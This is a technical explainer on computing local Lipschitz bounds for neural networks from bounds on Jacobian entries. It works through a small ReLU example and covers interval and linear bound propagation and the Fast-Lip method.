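# Local Lipschitz bounds for neural networks from bounds on the Jacobian

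## The Lipschitz constant on a region and its link to the Jacobian

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the fastest rate at which its output can change when its input changes. A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, passes it through alternating linear maps and simple nonlinear "activation" functions, and returns another list, such as a score for each class of object. Its *global* Lipschitz constant is the fastest rate of change over all possible inputs, while a *local* Lipschitz constant is the fastest rate over the inputs in some region, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 1% in each pixel.

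An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant can be used to prove that no sufficiently small change to an input, even one an attacker chose, will change a classifier's decision. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also connects the constant to fairness and to generalization, meaning performance on data outside the training set.

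Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, proved under a standard assumption of complexity theory that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the local Lipschitz constant even to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. For networks of practical size, people therefore settle for a proven upper bound. One family of methods first bounds every entry of the network's Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input) over the whole region, then takes a norm of the matrix of bounds.

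### Definitions

Let f be a network with d inputs and m outputs, and let S be the input region. S is a convex set, which means that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, and in practice it is nearly always a ball or a box around one input. After choosing a norm ‖·‖ to measure changes of input and another to measure changes of output, define

L(f, S) = sup ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖, over all pairs x ≠ y in S,

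where "sup" is the least number that no ratio exceeds. This is the local Lipschitz constant of f on S. It becomes the global constant when S is the whole input space. Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, warns against confusing it with the similar-sounding "locally Lipschitz", a property in mathematical analysis which requires only that some finite constant exist near each point.

The definition ranges over all pairs of points in the region, not just pairs that include its centre. Shi and colleagues point out that the analytical bounds by Avant and Morgansen use a simplified definition that does not cover the entire region, so they are not directly comparable with other bounds.

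The usual norms are the p-norms. For finite p, the p-norm of a vector v is (Σ |v_i|^p)^(1/p), and the ∞-norm is the largest |v_i|. These norms can differ greatly in high dimension. A change of 0.01 in each of the 784 pixels of a small image has size 0.01 in the ∞-norm, 0.28 in the 2-norm and 7.84 in the 1-norm, so a Lipschitz constant means little unless we know which norms it uses.

For a linear function f(x) = Ax + b the ratio in the definition is ‖A(x − y)‖ / ‖x − y‖, and its largest value is the induced norm of A:

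‖A‖ = max ‖Av‖ / ‖v‖, over all v ≠ 0.

When both norms are the ∞-norm, this has a simple formula, the largest row sum of absolute values:

‖A‖∞ = max over rows i of Σ_j |A_ij|.

To see why, let every entry of v have size at most 1. The i-th output, Σ_j A_ij v_j, is then at most Σ_j |A_ij|, and it reaches this value when each v_j is +1 or −1 with the same sign as A_ij. For the matrix with rows (1, −2) and (3, 1), the absolute row sums are 3 and 4, so the norm is 4, and the input change (1, 1) attains it. If the network has a single output, the Jacobian is one row and its ∞-norm is the sum of the absolute partial derivatives.

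A *sound bound* is a number proven to be at least L(f, S), and its *tightness* is how close it is to L(f, S). Usage of "local Lipschitz constant" also varies. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) applies the term to any number L that satisfies ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ on the region, and treats the smallest such number as the best. Below, "the constant" always means the smallest.

### A running example

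The following network is small enough to work through by hand. It has one input x, three neurons in its first hidden layer, two in its second, and one output. Its activation function is the ReLU, relu(z) = max(z, 0).

h1 = relu(x + 2), h2 = relu(2 − x), h3 = relu(x)

y1 = 2h1 + h2 − h3 − 5.5, y2 = h1 + 2h2 + h3 − 6.5

f = relu(y1) + relu(y2)

The input region is the interval [−1, 1]. On it, x + 2 and 2 − x are both at least 1, so h1 = x + 2 and h2 = 2 − x. Substituting these gives y1 = x + 0.5 − relu(x) and y2 = −x − 0.5 + relu(x). In other words y2 = −y1 throughout the region, and f is just the absolute value of y1. The function has three straight pieces:

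| Inputs | Slope of relu(x) | Slope of relu(y1) | Slope of relu(y2) | Derivative of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −0.5 to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Going from x = −1 to x = −0.5 lowers the output from 0.5 to 0, so the ratio of the distance between outputs to the distance between inputs is 1. Many pairs have a smaller ratio. For example, x = −1 and x = 1 have the same output, so their ratio is 0. No pair has a larger ratio than 1, so the true local Lipschitz constant on [−1, 1] is 1.

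### The Jacobian as a product

A network with H layers computes, for l = 1 to H − 1,

z_l = W_l h_{l−1} + b_l and h_l = σ(z_l), starting from h_0 = x,

and returns f(x) = W_H h_{H−1} + b_H. The W_l are matrices of weights, the b_l are vectors of biases, and σ is the activation function, which acts on each entry separately. The entries of z_l are the pre-activations. Convolutions and average pooling are linear maps and fit this form as they stand. Max-pooling needs a little rewriting, for which Zhang and colleagues use the identity max(a, b) = relu(a − b) + relu(b) − relu(−b).

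Wherever all the activation functions have derivatives, the chain rule gives

J(x) = W_H D_{H−1}(x) W_{H−1} ... D_1(x) W_1.

Each D_l(x) is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the slopes of layer l, meaning the derivatives of σ at that layer's pre-activations. For ReLU, a slope is 1 if the pre-activation is positive and 0 if it is negative. The weight matrices are constant, so the product depends on x only through the slopes. The biases do not appear in the product, but they affect the slopes by shifting the pre-activations.

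Write s1, s2, s3 for the slopes of the first layer in the running example and t1, t2 for those of the second. Multiplying out gives

J = t1(2s1 − s2 − s3) + t2(s1 − 2s2 + s3).

On [−1, 1] the neurons h1 and h2 are *fixed*: their slopes are 1 everywhere. The other three neurons are *undecided*, since their slopes change within the region. Setting s1 = s2 = 1 leaves

J = (t1 − t2)(1 − s3),

which reproduces the last column of the table.

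### From the largest Jacobian to the constant

Suppose first that f is smooth. Take two inputs x and y in S and walk from one to the other in a straight line, so that the position at time t is x + t(y − x), with t running from 0 to 1. The output changes at rate J(x + t(y − x))(y − x), and the total change is the integral of that rate:

f(y) − f(x) = ∫ J(x + t(y − x)) (y − x) dt, for t from 0 to 1.

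The norm of an integral is at most the integral of the norm, and ‖Jv‖ ≤ ‖J‖ ‖v‖ by the definition of the induced norm. Hence

‖f(y) − f(x)‖ ≤ (sup of ‖J(z)‖ over z in S) · ‖y − x‖.

Dividing by ‖y − x‖ shows that the largest Jacobian norm in the region is a sound bound on L(f, S).

The argument uses convexity only to ensure that the straight line between any two points in S stays inside S, but it fails without this condition. For example, suppose a function is flat at 0, climbs a ramp, and is then flat at 1, and let the region consist of the two flat parts without the ramp. The derivative is 0 everywhere in that region, but the outputs differ between the two parts. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states the same condition explicitly for networks with one output. Balls and boxes are convex, so the condition is not a restriction in practice.

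The bound is also tight. At any interior point z, some direction v satisfies ‖J(z)v‖ = ‖J(z)‖ ‖v‖, and a short enough step from z along v changes the output by nearly ‖J(z)‖ times the length of the step. So for smooth f, the Lipschitz constant equals the supremum of the Jacobian norm over the region (there may be no maximum if the region is open).

### The kink in ReLU

ReLU has no derivative at 0, so a network made from it has no Jacobian at inputs where some pre-activation crosses zero. The network is Lipschitz, so by Rademacher's theorem it is differentiable except on a set of measure zero. But the path from x to y may lie entirely inside that set. For example, f(x1, x2) = relu(x1 − x2) has no Jacobian anywhere on the line x1 = x2, so the integral of the Jacobian along that line is undefined.

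The standard fix is the Clarke Jacobian. At a point x, it is the convex hull (all weighted averages) of the limits of convergent sequences of Jacobians, taken at points that approach x and where f is differentiable. Where f is smooth, this set contains only the ordinary Jacobian. For ReLU, it is {0} to the left of zero, {1} to the right, and the interval [0, 1] at zero. In the running example, it is [−1, 1] at x = −0.5, where the derivative jumps from −1 to 1, and [0, 1] at x = 0.

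Jordan and Dimakis proved that with this replacement the equality survives. If f is Lipschitz on an open set S, then for any choice of the two norms

L(f, S) = sup of ‖G‖, over all x in S and all G in the Clarke Jacobian of f at x.

Their statement requires S to be open but omits that it must also be convex. Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* that the proof needs convexity because it uses the line segment between two inputs. Openness is only a formality for continuous networks, because a closed ball or box has the same Lipschitz constant as its interior.

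The kinks do not increase the supremum. If G is a weighted average of matrices G_1, ..., G_k, the triangle inequality gives ‖G‖ ≤ max ‖G_i‖, and here each G_i is a limit of ordinary Jacobians. *LipBaB* (2021) concludes that an algorithm can ignore the non-differentiable points. For a piecewise linear network, Splittgerber states that the constant is the largest induced norm among the matrices of the finitely many linear pieces in the region. In the running example, that is the largest of |−1|, |1| and |0|.

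This is also why sampling cannot replace a proof. Each Jacobian at a differentiable input gives a lower bound on the constant, and even the largest of many samples may be far too low. Nazarov and colleagues tested sampling on a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. An integer-programming solver gave the exact constant, 349.7. The largest norm among 150,000 uniformly sampled Jacobians was 277.2, about 21% too low. On networks with 8 neurons per layer the shortfall was under 1%, so the smallest test cases make sampling look more accurate than it was on the larger network.

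### Why free slopes are safe

To compute an upper bound without knowing which combinations of slopes occur in the region, a method can let every undecided slope take any value in [0, 1], independently of the others, and look for the largest norm among the resulting products. This is sound because arbitrarily close to any input there are inputs where the chain rule is valid with every slope equal to 0 or 1. The products at those inputs, and their limits, are among the ones the method considers. The remaining members of the Clarke Jacobian are averages of such limits, so their norms cannot exceed the largest norm among those limits.

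The enlarged set can contain matrices that are not derivatives of the network anywhere. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − relu(x) + relu(−x), which equals x and so has derivative 1 everywhere. Both ReLUs have their kink at x = 0, where the chain rule with free slopes gives every value from 0 to 2. PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, and so returns 2 there. Using such a value only loosens an upper bound, but it makes a lower bound wrong. Nazarov and colleagues therefore note that derivatives from automatic differentiation guarantee only one direction of the inequality.

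Jordan and Dimakis say that a network with d inputs is in *general position* if, for every set of k neurons, the inputs at which all k pre-activations are zero form a finite union of polytopes of dimension d − k (so no such inputs exist when k exceeds d). For these networks, the set of chain-rule answers at each input is exactly the Clarke Jacobian. The set of weights for which a network is not in general position has measure zero. The running example is not in general position, since y1 and y2 are both zero at x = −0.5, but choosing the slopes freely there still gives the correct set, [−1, 1], as the range of t1 − t2.

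General position removes the discrepancy only at individual inputs. Over a region, free slopes can still combine a value that one neuron takes in one corner with a value that another neuron takes elsewhere. In the running example, t1 = t2 = 1 never occurs away from the kink, because y1 and y2 have opposite signs. Yet the expression (t1 − t2)(1 − s3) stays between −1 and 1 whatever the three slopes are, so maximizing it exactly would still give the true constant. With many undecided neurons, exact maximization takes too much computation, because n of them have 2^n combinations of zeros and ones.

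### From bounds on entries to a bound on the norm

The cheaper course is to bound each entry of the Jacobian by itself. Suppose a method has found numbers L_ij and U_ij such that L_ij ≤ J_ij(x) ≤ U_ij for every x in S where the Jacobian exists. Let M_ij be the larger of |L_ij| and |U_ij|, so that |J_ij(x)| ≤ M_ij throughout the region. Then, for every p from 1 to ∞,

L(f, S) ≤ ‖M‖ₚ,

where the p-norm measures both inputs and outputs. Zhang and colleagues prove this, and the proof is short. Take any vector v and write |v| for the vector of its absolute values. The i-th entry of Jv satisfies

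|Σ_j J_ij v_j| ≤ Σ_j |J_ij| |v_j| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |v_j|,

and the right-hand side is the i-th entry of M|v|. Enlarging the entries of a vector in absolute value never reduces its p-norm, so ‖Jv‖ₚ ≤ ‖M|v|‖ₚ ≤ ‖M‖ₚ ‖v‖ₚ, since v and |v| have the same norm. This holds for every v, hence ‖J(x)‖ₚ ≤ ‖M‖ₚ at every differentiable x. The limits and averages in the Clarke Jacobian obey the same entrywise limits, and the theorem of Jordan and Dimakis does the rest.

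This step loses information even if every M_ij is as small as possible, because the entries of the Jacobian may reach their maxima at different inputs. Take f(x) = max(x_1, ..., x_n) on a region where each of the n inputs is the largest somewhere. Its gradient, wherever it exists, has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so its Lipschitz constant in the ∞-norm is 1. But every entry equals 1 at some point of the region, so M is a row of n ones and the bound is n. For an image with thousands of pixels, the gap could be very large, although real networks may be far from this extreme.

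The entrywise bound also discards the signs of the entries. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has 2-norm √2, but the matrix of its absolute values has 2-norm 2, so the bound is loose by a factor of √2 even for a linear function. Both matrices have ∞-norm 2, because the ∞-norm depends only on the absolute values of the entries, so it suits entrywise methods. For this norm, Zhang and colleagues also bound the sum of the entries of known sign in each row, which avoids part of the loss from entries reaching their maxima at different inputs.

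The Jacobian of the running example has a single entry, so taking its norm does not loosen the bound. If a method gives a bound above 1 on [−1, 1], the excess comes entirely from how the method bounded that entry.

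## Why a bound for a small region can be much smaller than one for all inputs

The simplest sound bound holds for every input and takes no account of the region. The Jacobian is a product of weight matrices and slope matrices, and the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, so

‖J(x)‖ ≤ ‖W_H‖ ‖D_{H−1}(x)‖ ‖W_{H−1}‖ ... ‖D_1(x)‖ ‖W_1‖.

In any p-norm, the norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry in absolute value. The slopes of ReLU and tanh lie between 0 and 1, so the D factors are at most 1 and the bound is the product of the norms of the weight matrices. The sigmoid has a slope of at most 1/4, so each sigmoid layer contributes a further factor of 1/4. Zhang and colleagues trace this bound to a 2013 paper by Szegedy and others. The bound is popular because it takes very little computation and gradient descent can reduce it during training.

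In the running example, the ∞-norms of the three weight matrices are 1, 4 and 2, and their product is 8. The true Lipschitz constant is 3 on the whole line, 1 on [−1, 1] and 0 on [0.2, 0.4]. The function's slope has absolute value 3 to the left of −3.5 and to the right of 2.25.

Part of the excess comes from assuming that the layers' worst directions line up. The second matrix has rows (2, 1, −1) and (1, 2, 1). It stretches a change by its full factor of 4 only if the change is a multiple of (1, 1, −1) or (1, 1, 1). But where all three first-layer neurons are on, a unit step in x changes their outputs by (1, −1, 1), which the second matrix maps to (0, 0).

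The rest comes from letting every slope take its worst value. If we multiply the matrices out exactly but leave all five slopes free in [0, 1], the largest possible |J| is 3, reached when s1 = t1 = t2 = 1 and s2 = 0. So misalignment accounts for the difference between 8 and 3, and the slopes account for the difference between 3 and the constants on the smaller regions. Restricting the inputs can help only by narrowing the ranges of the slopes.

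Misalignment alone can put the norm product well above the Lipschitz constant, even for simple functions. The network relu(y) + relu(−y) computes the absolute value of y, and it has a norm product of 2 and a Lipschitz constant of 1. Splittgerber trained ReLU networks on data from the absolute value function, and over 20 random initializations the norm product averaged 3.12 and the exact global Lipschitz constant averaged 1.15.

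The excess can also grow exponentially with depth. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, generated random networks in which every weight matrix had a 2-norm between 2 and 2.5. The product of these norms was 67 for 5 layers, about 3 × 10¹⁰ for 30 layers and about 4 × 10²¹ for 60. At the input on which they centred their regions, the Jacobian norms were 0.235, 0.0015 and 0.0000063 respectively.

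### From the region to the slopes

The methods that exploit the region all start by finding a range for every pre-activation, and the cheapest way is interval arithmetic. Suppose each output h_j of the previous layer lies between a_j and c_j. Then the pre-activation z_i = Σ_j w_ij h_j + b_i lies between

l_i = b_i + Σ (w_ij a_j where w_ij > 0) + Σ (w_ij c_j where w_ij < 0)

and the number u_i obtained by swapping a_j and c_j. Applying an increasing activation function to l_i and u_i gives the range of the neuron's output, and the calculation moves on to the next layer. The first layer needs no approximation. If the region is a ball of radius r around x0 in the p-norm, a first-layer pre-activation with weight vector w and bias b ranges over exactly w·x0 + b ± r‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

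The range [l, u] of a pre-activation then gives a range for the slope. Write σ for the sigmoid function, σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) for its slope, and m for the larger of −l and u. The rules, as Zhang and colleagues give them, are:

| Activation function | Slope if l ≥ 0 | Slope if u ≤ 0 | Slope if l < 0 < u |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Leaky ReLU (slope a below zero) | 1 | a | a to 1 |
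| Sigmoid | σ′(u) to σ′(l) | σ′(l) to σ′(u) | σ′(m) to 1/4 |
| Tanh | 1 − tanh²(u) to 1 − tanh²(l) | 1 − tanh²(l) to 1 − tanh²(u) | 1 − tanh²(m) to 1 |

Sigmoid and tanh are steepest at 0 and flatten out on both sides. On any interval, their slope is therefore largest at the point nearest to 0 and smallest at the point farthest from it. The slope of tanh ranges from 0.07 to 0.42 on [1, 2], and from 0.07 to 1 on [−1, 2]. The rule for tanh that Xu and Sivaranjani print takes the upper slope from whichever endpoint is nearer to 0, which is wrong when 0 lies between the endpoints. For [−1, 2] it gives 0.42, although the slope at 0 is 1.

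For ReLU and leaky ReLU, narrowing a pre-activation's range doesn't tighten the bounds on the neuron's slope until the range excludes 0. The neuron is then fixed, and its slope is known exactly. For sigmoid and tanh, narrowing the range tightens these bounds a little whenever it moves an endpoint that determines them, but the slope is never known exactly while the range has positive length.

### Intervals and linear bounds

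Interval arithmetic treats the outputs of a layer as if they could vary independently. Take the region [−0.4, −0.2] in the running example. There h1 = x + 2 lies in [1.6, 1.8], h2 = 2 − x lies in [2.2, 2.4], and h3 = 0. Adding the extremes gives

y1 = 2h1 + h2 − 5.5 in [−0.1, 0.5],

y2 = h1 + 2h2 − 6.5 in [−0.5, 0.1],

so both second-layer neurons remain undecided. But h1 is largest at x = −0.2 and h2 is largest at x = −0.4, so the upper end of the range for y1 would need x to have two values at once.

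Linear bounds avoid this by keeping x in the calculation. Substituting for h1 and h2 gives y1 = x + 0.5, which lies in [0.1, 0.3], and y2 = −x − 0.5, which lies in [−0.3, −0.1]. So the first neuron is on and the second is off throughout the region.

Here the substitution is exact because the first-layer neurons are all fixed. An undecided ReLU has a kink, so it needs a line below it and a line above it:

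αz ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for l ≤ z ≤ u and any α in [0, 1].

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain how to chain these lines together in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. To find an upper limit for a quantity, they write it as a linear function of the last layer's outputs, then replace each output with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and its lower line if its coefficient is negative. They then write the pre-activations in terms of the previous layer's outputs and repeat the process until only the network's inputs remain. The maximum of the resulting linear function over a box is easy to find because it occurs where each input with a positive coefficient is at its upper end and every other input is at its lower end. Swapping the upper and lower lines and taking the minimum gives a lower limit. This procedure, called linear bound propagation,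 is the core of the 2018 CROWN algorithm and its successors.

On the larger region [−1, 1], h3 is undecided, with l = −1 and u = 1. Its lines are αx and (x + 1)/2. After exact substitution for h1 and h2, y1 = x + 0.5 − h3. Since h3 has a negative coefficient, the upper limit for y1 uses the lower line:

y1 ≤ x + 0.5 − αx.

With α = 1, the upper limit on y1 is 0.5 for every x, while with α = 0 it rises to 1.5 at x = 1. The lower limit uses the upper line and gives y1 ≥ x + 0.5 − (x + 1)/2 = x/2, which is at least −0.5. With α = 1, the result is therefore [−0.5, 0.5], which is the true range, while intervals give [−3.5, 3.5]. The original CROWN chooses α by a rule of thumb, and a later version, α-CROWN, searches for a good value by gradient descent.

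The lines for a layer depend on its pre-activation ranges, so the ranges for earlier layers must be computed first. The tightest approach that Li and colleagues describe repeats the backward substitution for every pre-activation whose range it needs. Each substitution takes about as long as computing a gradient, but a network may have thousands of neurons. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, save time by computing intervals first and running linear bounds only for the neurons that intervals leave undecided. For ReLU, this doesn't loosen the bounds on the slopes, because the skipped neurons already have fixed slopes that a tighter range cannot change. Tighter ranges in one layer also bring the two lines closer together, which tightens the ranges in later layers.

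The proofs of all these bounds assume exact arithmetic. LeCates and Wu note that their program, like the other leading tools, uses ordinary floating-point numbers, so its guarantees hold only up to rounding error.

### What fixed neurons are worth

On [−0.4, −0.2] the first-layer slopes are s1 = s2 = 1 and s3 = 0, so J = t1 − t2. Interval bounds leave t1 and t2 free and allow any derivative from −1 to 1, whereas linear bounds fix J at 1. The largest absolute value is 1 either way, so a method that maximizes t1 − t2 exactly loses only the sign of the derivative, while methods that need less computation lose more information.

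*Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021) describes a local version of the norm product. It deletes the rows and columns of the weight matrices that belong to neurons with constant output on the region, then multiplies the norms of the reduced matrices. On [−0.4, −0.2], h3 is off, so its column is deleted from the second matrix, whose norm falls from 4 to 3. Interval bounds allow no further deletions, so the Lipschitz bound is 1 × 3 × 2 = 6. Linear bounds also show that y2 is off, which reduces the last matrix to a single 1 and the Lipschitz bound to 1 × 3 × 1 = 3.

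That is still three times the true constant, because deletion narrows the range of slopes but the product of norms still treats the directions that the matrices stretch most as if they lined up. On [0.2, 0.4], interval bounds are enough to show that y2 is off and the other four neurons are on. Multiplying out the matrices then gives the exact constant, 0, while the product of the reduced norms is 1 × 4 × 1 = 4. Deletion helps most when the deleted rows and columns align with the directions that a matrix stretches most. The same 2021 paper therefore trains the network to have more constant neurons, partly by using a ReLU with an upper limit, which is flat above that limit as well as below zero.

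*Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (Han and Kim, 2025) also attributes most of the looseness in such bounds to undecided ReLUs. Han and Kim replace some of these ReLUs with linear functions, whose slopes are known everywhere, and then retrain the network. They state a lemma that replacing an undecided ReLU with a linear function of slope at most 1 cannot increase the local Lipschitz constant. For slopes between 0 and 1, this seems right for bounds that add up absolute values, but it is false for the constant itself. For example, relu(x) − relu(x) is always 0, but replacing the first term with x gives x − relu(x), which has Lipschitz constant 1 on [−1, 1].

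### Shrinking the region

As the region shrinks around an input, the range of every pre-activation shrinks to a single value. If none of these values is 0, every ReLU stays either active or inactive throughout a small enough region, and the lower and upper bounds on each entry of the Jacobian both equal the true entry. In the ∞-norm, the bound on the Lipschitz constant is then exactly the norm of the Jacobian at that input. In the 2-norm, an entrywise method may still give a bound larger than the norm of the Jacobian, because the method discards the signs of the entries. For sigmoid and tanh, the bound approaches its limit gradually as the region shrinks.

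Differentiability at the input isn't quite enough. The earlier example 2x − relu(x) + relu(−x) is differentiable at 0, but both its neurons stay undecided on every region around 0.

How small the region must be depends on how the pre-activations are bounded. Consider the interval from −0.3 − r to −0.3 + r in the running example. Linear bounds put y1 in 0.2 ± r, so they fix its sign when r is below 0.2. Interval bounds put y1 in 0.2 ± 3r, so they fix its sign only when r is below about 0.067. This looseness can compound in a deep network. On an ∞-norm ball, the half-width of an interval can grow at each layer by a factor of as much as the ∞-norm of the weight matrix, which reintroduces the assumption that the layers' worst directions line up, this time in the pre-activation bounds.

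Xu and Sivaranjani tested this limit on the random networks described above, which have leaky ReLU activations, 128 neurons per layer and five inputs. Their method feeds local slope ranges into a semidefinite program (a kind of convex optimization over matrices) instead of bounding the Jacobian entry by entry. Its most accurate variant gave these bounds in the 2-norm:

| Radius of the ball | 5 layers | 30 layers |
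|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 1.8 × 10⁶ |
| 1 | 9.18 | 9.4 × 10⁵ |
| 1/5 | 1.61 | 8.5 × 10⁴ |
| 1/25 | 0.946 | 0.0090 |
| 1/125 | 0.304 | 0.0021 |
| 1/625 | 0.235 | 0.0022 |
| 1/3125 | 0.235 | 0.0015 |
| Jacobian norm at the centre | 0.235 | 0.0015 |

In the deeper network, the bound fell by a factor of more than nine million between radius 1/5 and radius 1/25. The slight rise from 0.0021 to 0.0022 cannot be a rise in the true constant, since the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. One can use 0.0021 for both balls, because a bound that holds for a region holds for every part of it.

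Narrow slope ranges help little if the next stage discards them. A much faster variant of the same method replaces the lower limit of each positive slope range with 0, so it loses the information that a neuron is on. For the 5-layer network, its bound was still 10.3 at radius 1/3125, about 44 times the norm at the centre.

### Growing the region

As the region grows, more pre-activation ranges contain 0. Eventually nearly every neuron is undecided (a few may have pre-activations with the same sign for all inputs), and enlarging the region further doesn't change the bound, which then holds for all inputs. In the running example, the bound from exact maximization over free slopes levels off at 3, which happens to be the true global constant.

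Zhang and colleagues plotted this behaviour for four image classifiers with 5 to 10 layers, including ReLU, leaky ReLU and tanh networks. They picked a random image for each dataset and computed their RecurJac bound, which multiplies out the Jacobian while keeping track of known signs, on ∞-norm balls of increasing radius. On every network the bound rose with the radius and then flattened out. The plateau was still orders of magnitude below the norm product, even though the region was by then too large to tighten the bound. Multiplying out the matrices therefore accounts for the gap between the norm product and the plateau, while restricting the inputs to a small region accounts for the further drop below the plateau at small radii.

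For some methods and norms, the bound can level off above the norm product as the region grows. In the ∞-norm, with activation slopes between 0 and 1, entrywise interval bounds on the Jacobian never give a larger Lipschitz bound than the norm product, because that norm depends only on the absolute values of a matrix's entries. In the 2-norm, they can give a larger one. For a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained to predict the age of abalone, Splittgerber obtained a global interval bound of 15.22, compared with a norm product of 14.27 and an exact constant of 11.21. Both bounds take little compute, so it makes sense to compute both and keep the smaller.

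### When a smaller region helps little

The bounds above mix two effects: the function may really be less steep on a smaller region, and the method may become more accurate there. Splittgerber isolated the first by computing exact constants with ExLipBaB, which splits the region until the network is linear on the pieces that matter. The test network had 11 inputs, two hidden layers of 24 neurons and one output, and was trained on wine-quality data. Its activation function, GroupSort, sorts the pre-activations in pairs instead of acting on each separately. For boxes centred on the origin, the constants in the 2-norm were:

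| Half-width of the box | Exact constant | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 5.1 |
| 0.2 | 3.61 | 40.4 |
| 0.4 | 4.12 | 136 |
| 1 | 4.23 | 365 |
| All inputs | 4.23 | 377 |

Even the smallest box lowers the Lipschitz constant by only 22%, and no better method could lower it further, since these values are exact. The norm product for this network is 6.10, so replacing it with the exact global constant improves the bound more than then restricting the inputs to the smallest box. Computation time falls much more, by a factor of about 70, because a smaller box intersects fewer of the network's linear pieces.

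The activation function may be part of the reason. Sorting a pair of numbers either leaves them in place or swaps them, so it never zeroes out a direction, whereas an inactive ReLU contributes nothing to the Jacobian. But the 22% comes from one network and one centre, and the figure may differ elsewhere.

A local bound is not much smaller than a global one if the network is about equally steep everywhere, or if the region includes one of its steepest parts. Xu and Sivaranjani recommend a global method that needs less computation when the region is large or the network behaves similarly across its domain.

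For an image classifier, the region may have to be surprisingly small before the bound falls much. One example is a classifier of handwritten digits with three hidden layers of 128 neurons and ELU activations, which resemble ReLU but flatten out gradually below zero. At a 2-norm radius of 1/2, the bounds for different images were all 78.7110 to four decimal places. At radius 1/8 they were still about 78.6, although that radius, spread evenly over the 784 pixels, changes each by less than half a percent of its range. The bounds fell substantially only at smaller radii, and at 1/256 they ranged from 14.6 to 21.1, depending on the image. The slope rule printed in the paper for ELU is wrong for negative inputs, so these figures are only as reliable as the code that produced them.

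## Fast-Lip: interval bounds passed through the Jacobian layer by layer

Once every slope has a range, the next step is to bound the entries of the product W_H D_{H−1} ... D_1 W_1. The simplest way is to multiply the matrices one after another, keeping an interval for each entry of the partial product. Weng, Zhang and colleagues introduced this method for ReLU networks with many layers in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) and named it Fast-Lip. An earlier local bound by Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) covered only networks with one hidden layer and a differentiable activation function, which rules out ReLU.

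Fast-Lip takes its pre-activation ranges from Fast-Lin, a second method in the same paper. Fast-Lin is a form of linear bound propagation in which the lines above and below each undecided ReLU have the same slope, so α = u/(u − l) in the earlier notation. The upper and lower limits therefore share one set of coefficients, which saves computation.

### One hidden layer

With one hidden layer, the Jacobian is W_2 D_1 W_1. Input k affects output j through each hidden neuron i, and when that neuron is on, the path contributes the product of its two weights, p_i = (W_2)_ji (W_1)_ik. Writing s_i for the slope of neuron i,

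J_jk = Σ_i s_i p_i.

Neurons that are off throughout the region drop out of the sum. For the others, let

C = Σ p_i over the neurons that are always on,

N = Σ p_i over the undecided neurons with p_i < 0,

P = Σ p_i over the undecided neurons with p_i > 0.

Then C + N ≤ J_jk ≤ C + P, so |J_jk| is at most M_jk = max(|C + N|, |C + P|). The norm of the matrix M bounds the Lipschitz constant.

In the running example, y1 is the output of a network of this kind, with weight products 2, −1 and −1. On [−1, 1] the first two neurons are always on and the third is undecided, so C = 1, N = −1 and P = 0. The derivative of y1 therefore lies in [0, 1]. This interval is the tightest possible, because the derivative is 1 to the left of zero and 0 to the right.

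If the slopes can vary independently between 0 and 1, the interval for each entry is exact. The sum is linear in the slopes and each slope appears once, so the sum is largest when every undecided neuron with a positive product is on and every one with a negative product is off. That choice gives C + P, and the opposite choice gives C + N. The interval can be loose only because the region may contain no input that produces the required combination of slopes.

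Different entries may need different combinations, though, because a neuron can have a positive product for one input and a negative product for another. Finding the combination that maximizes the norm of the whole gradient is much harder. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang that maximizing the gradient's 1-norm is NP-complete even with one hidden layer. For a network with one output, this 1-norm determines the Lipschitz constant in the ∞-norm. Bounding the entries separately takes only one easy sum per input, but the result has the looseness already described for entrywise bounds.

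Weng and colleagues also describe a variant that bounds the norm of one output's gradient as a whole instead of entry by entry. It takes the norm of the gradient's always-on part and adds the norm of each undecided neuron's contribution. They expect this bound to be looser, and it can never be tighter, because each M_k is at most |C_k| plus the absolute values of the undecided products for input k. By the triangle inequality, the norm of M is then at most the variant's total.

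### More than one hidden layer

In a deeper network, the first multiplication produces intervals, which replace a weight matrix in the next multiplication. Let Y be the partial product so far, starting from the output. Its entry Y_ji is the derivative of output j with respect to the output of neuron i in some hidden layer. The next partial product has entries Σ_i Y_ji s_i w_ik, where the w_ik are the weights leading into that layer.

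If Y_ji lies in [a, c], the range of Y_ji s_i depends on the neuron:

| Neuron i | Range of Y_ji s_i |
|---|---|
| Always on | [a, c] |
| Always off | [0, 0] |
| Undecided | [min(a, 0), max(c, 0)] |

Fast-Lip then adds up these ranges, weighted by the w_ik, using the same interval arithmetic that bounds the pre-activations. Repeating this step down to W_1 gives an interval for every entry of the Jacobian. Starting from the input works the same way, with rows and columns exchanged.

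The original method is for ReLU only. The reference code, *bound_fastlin_fastlip.py* (Zhang, 2018), also has a version for leaky ReLU.

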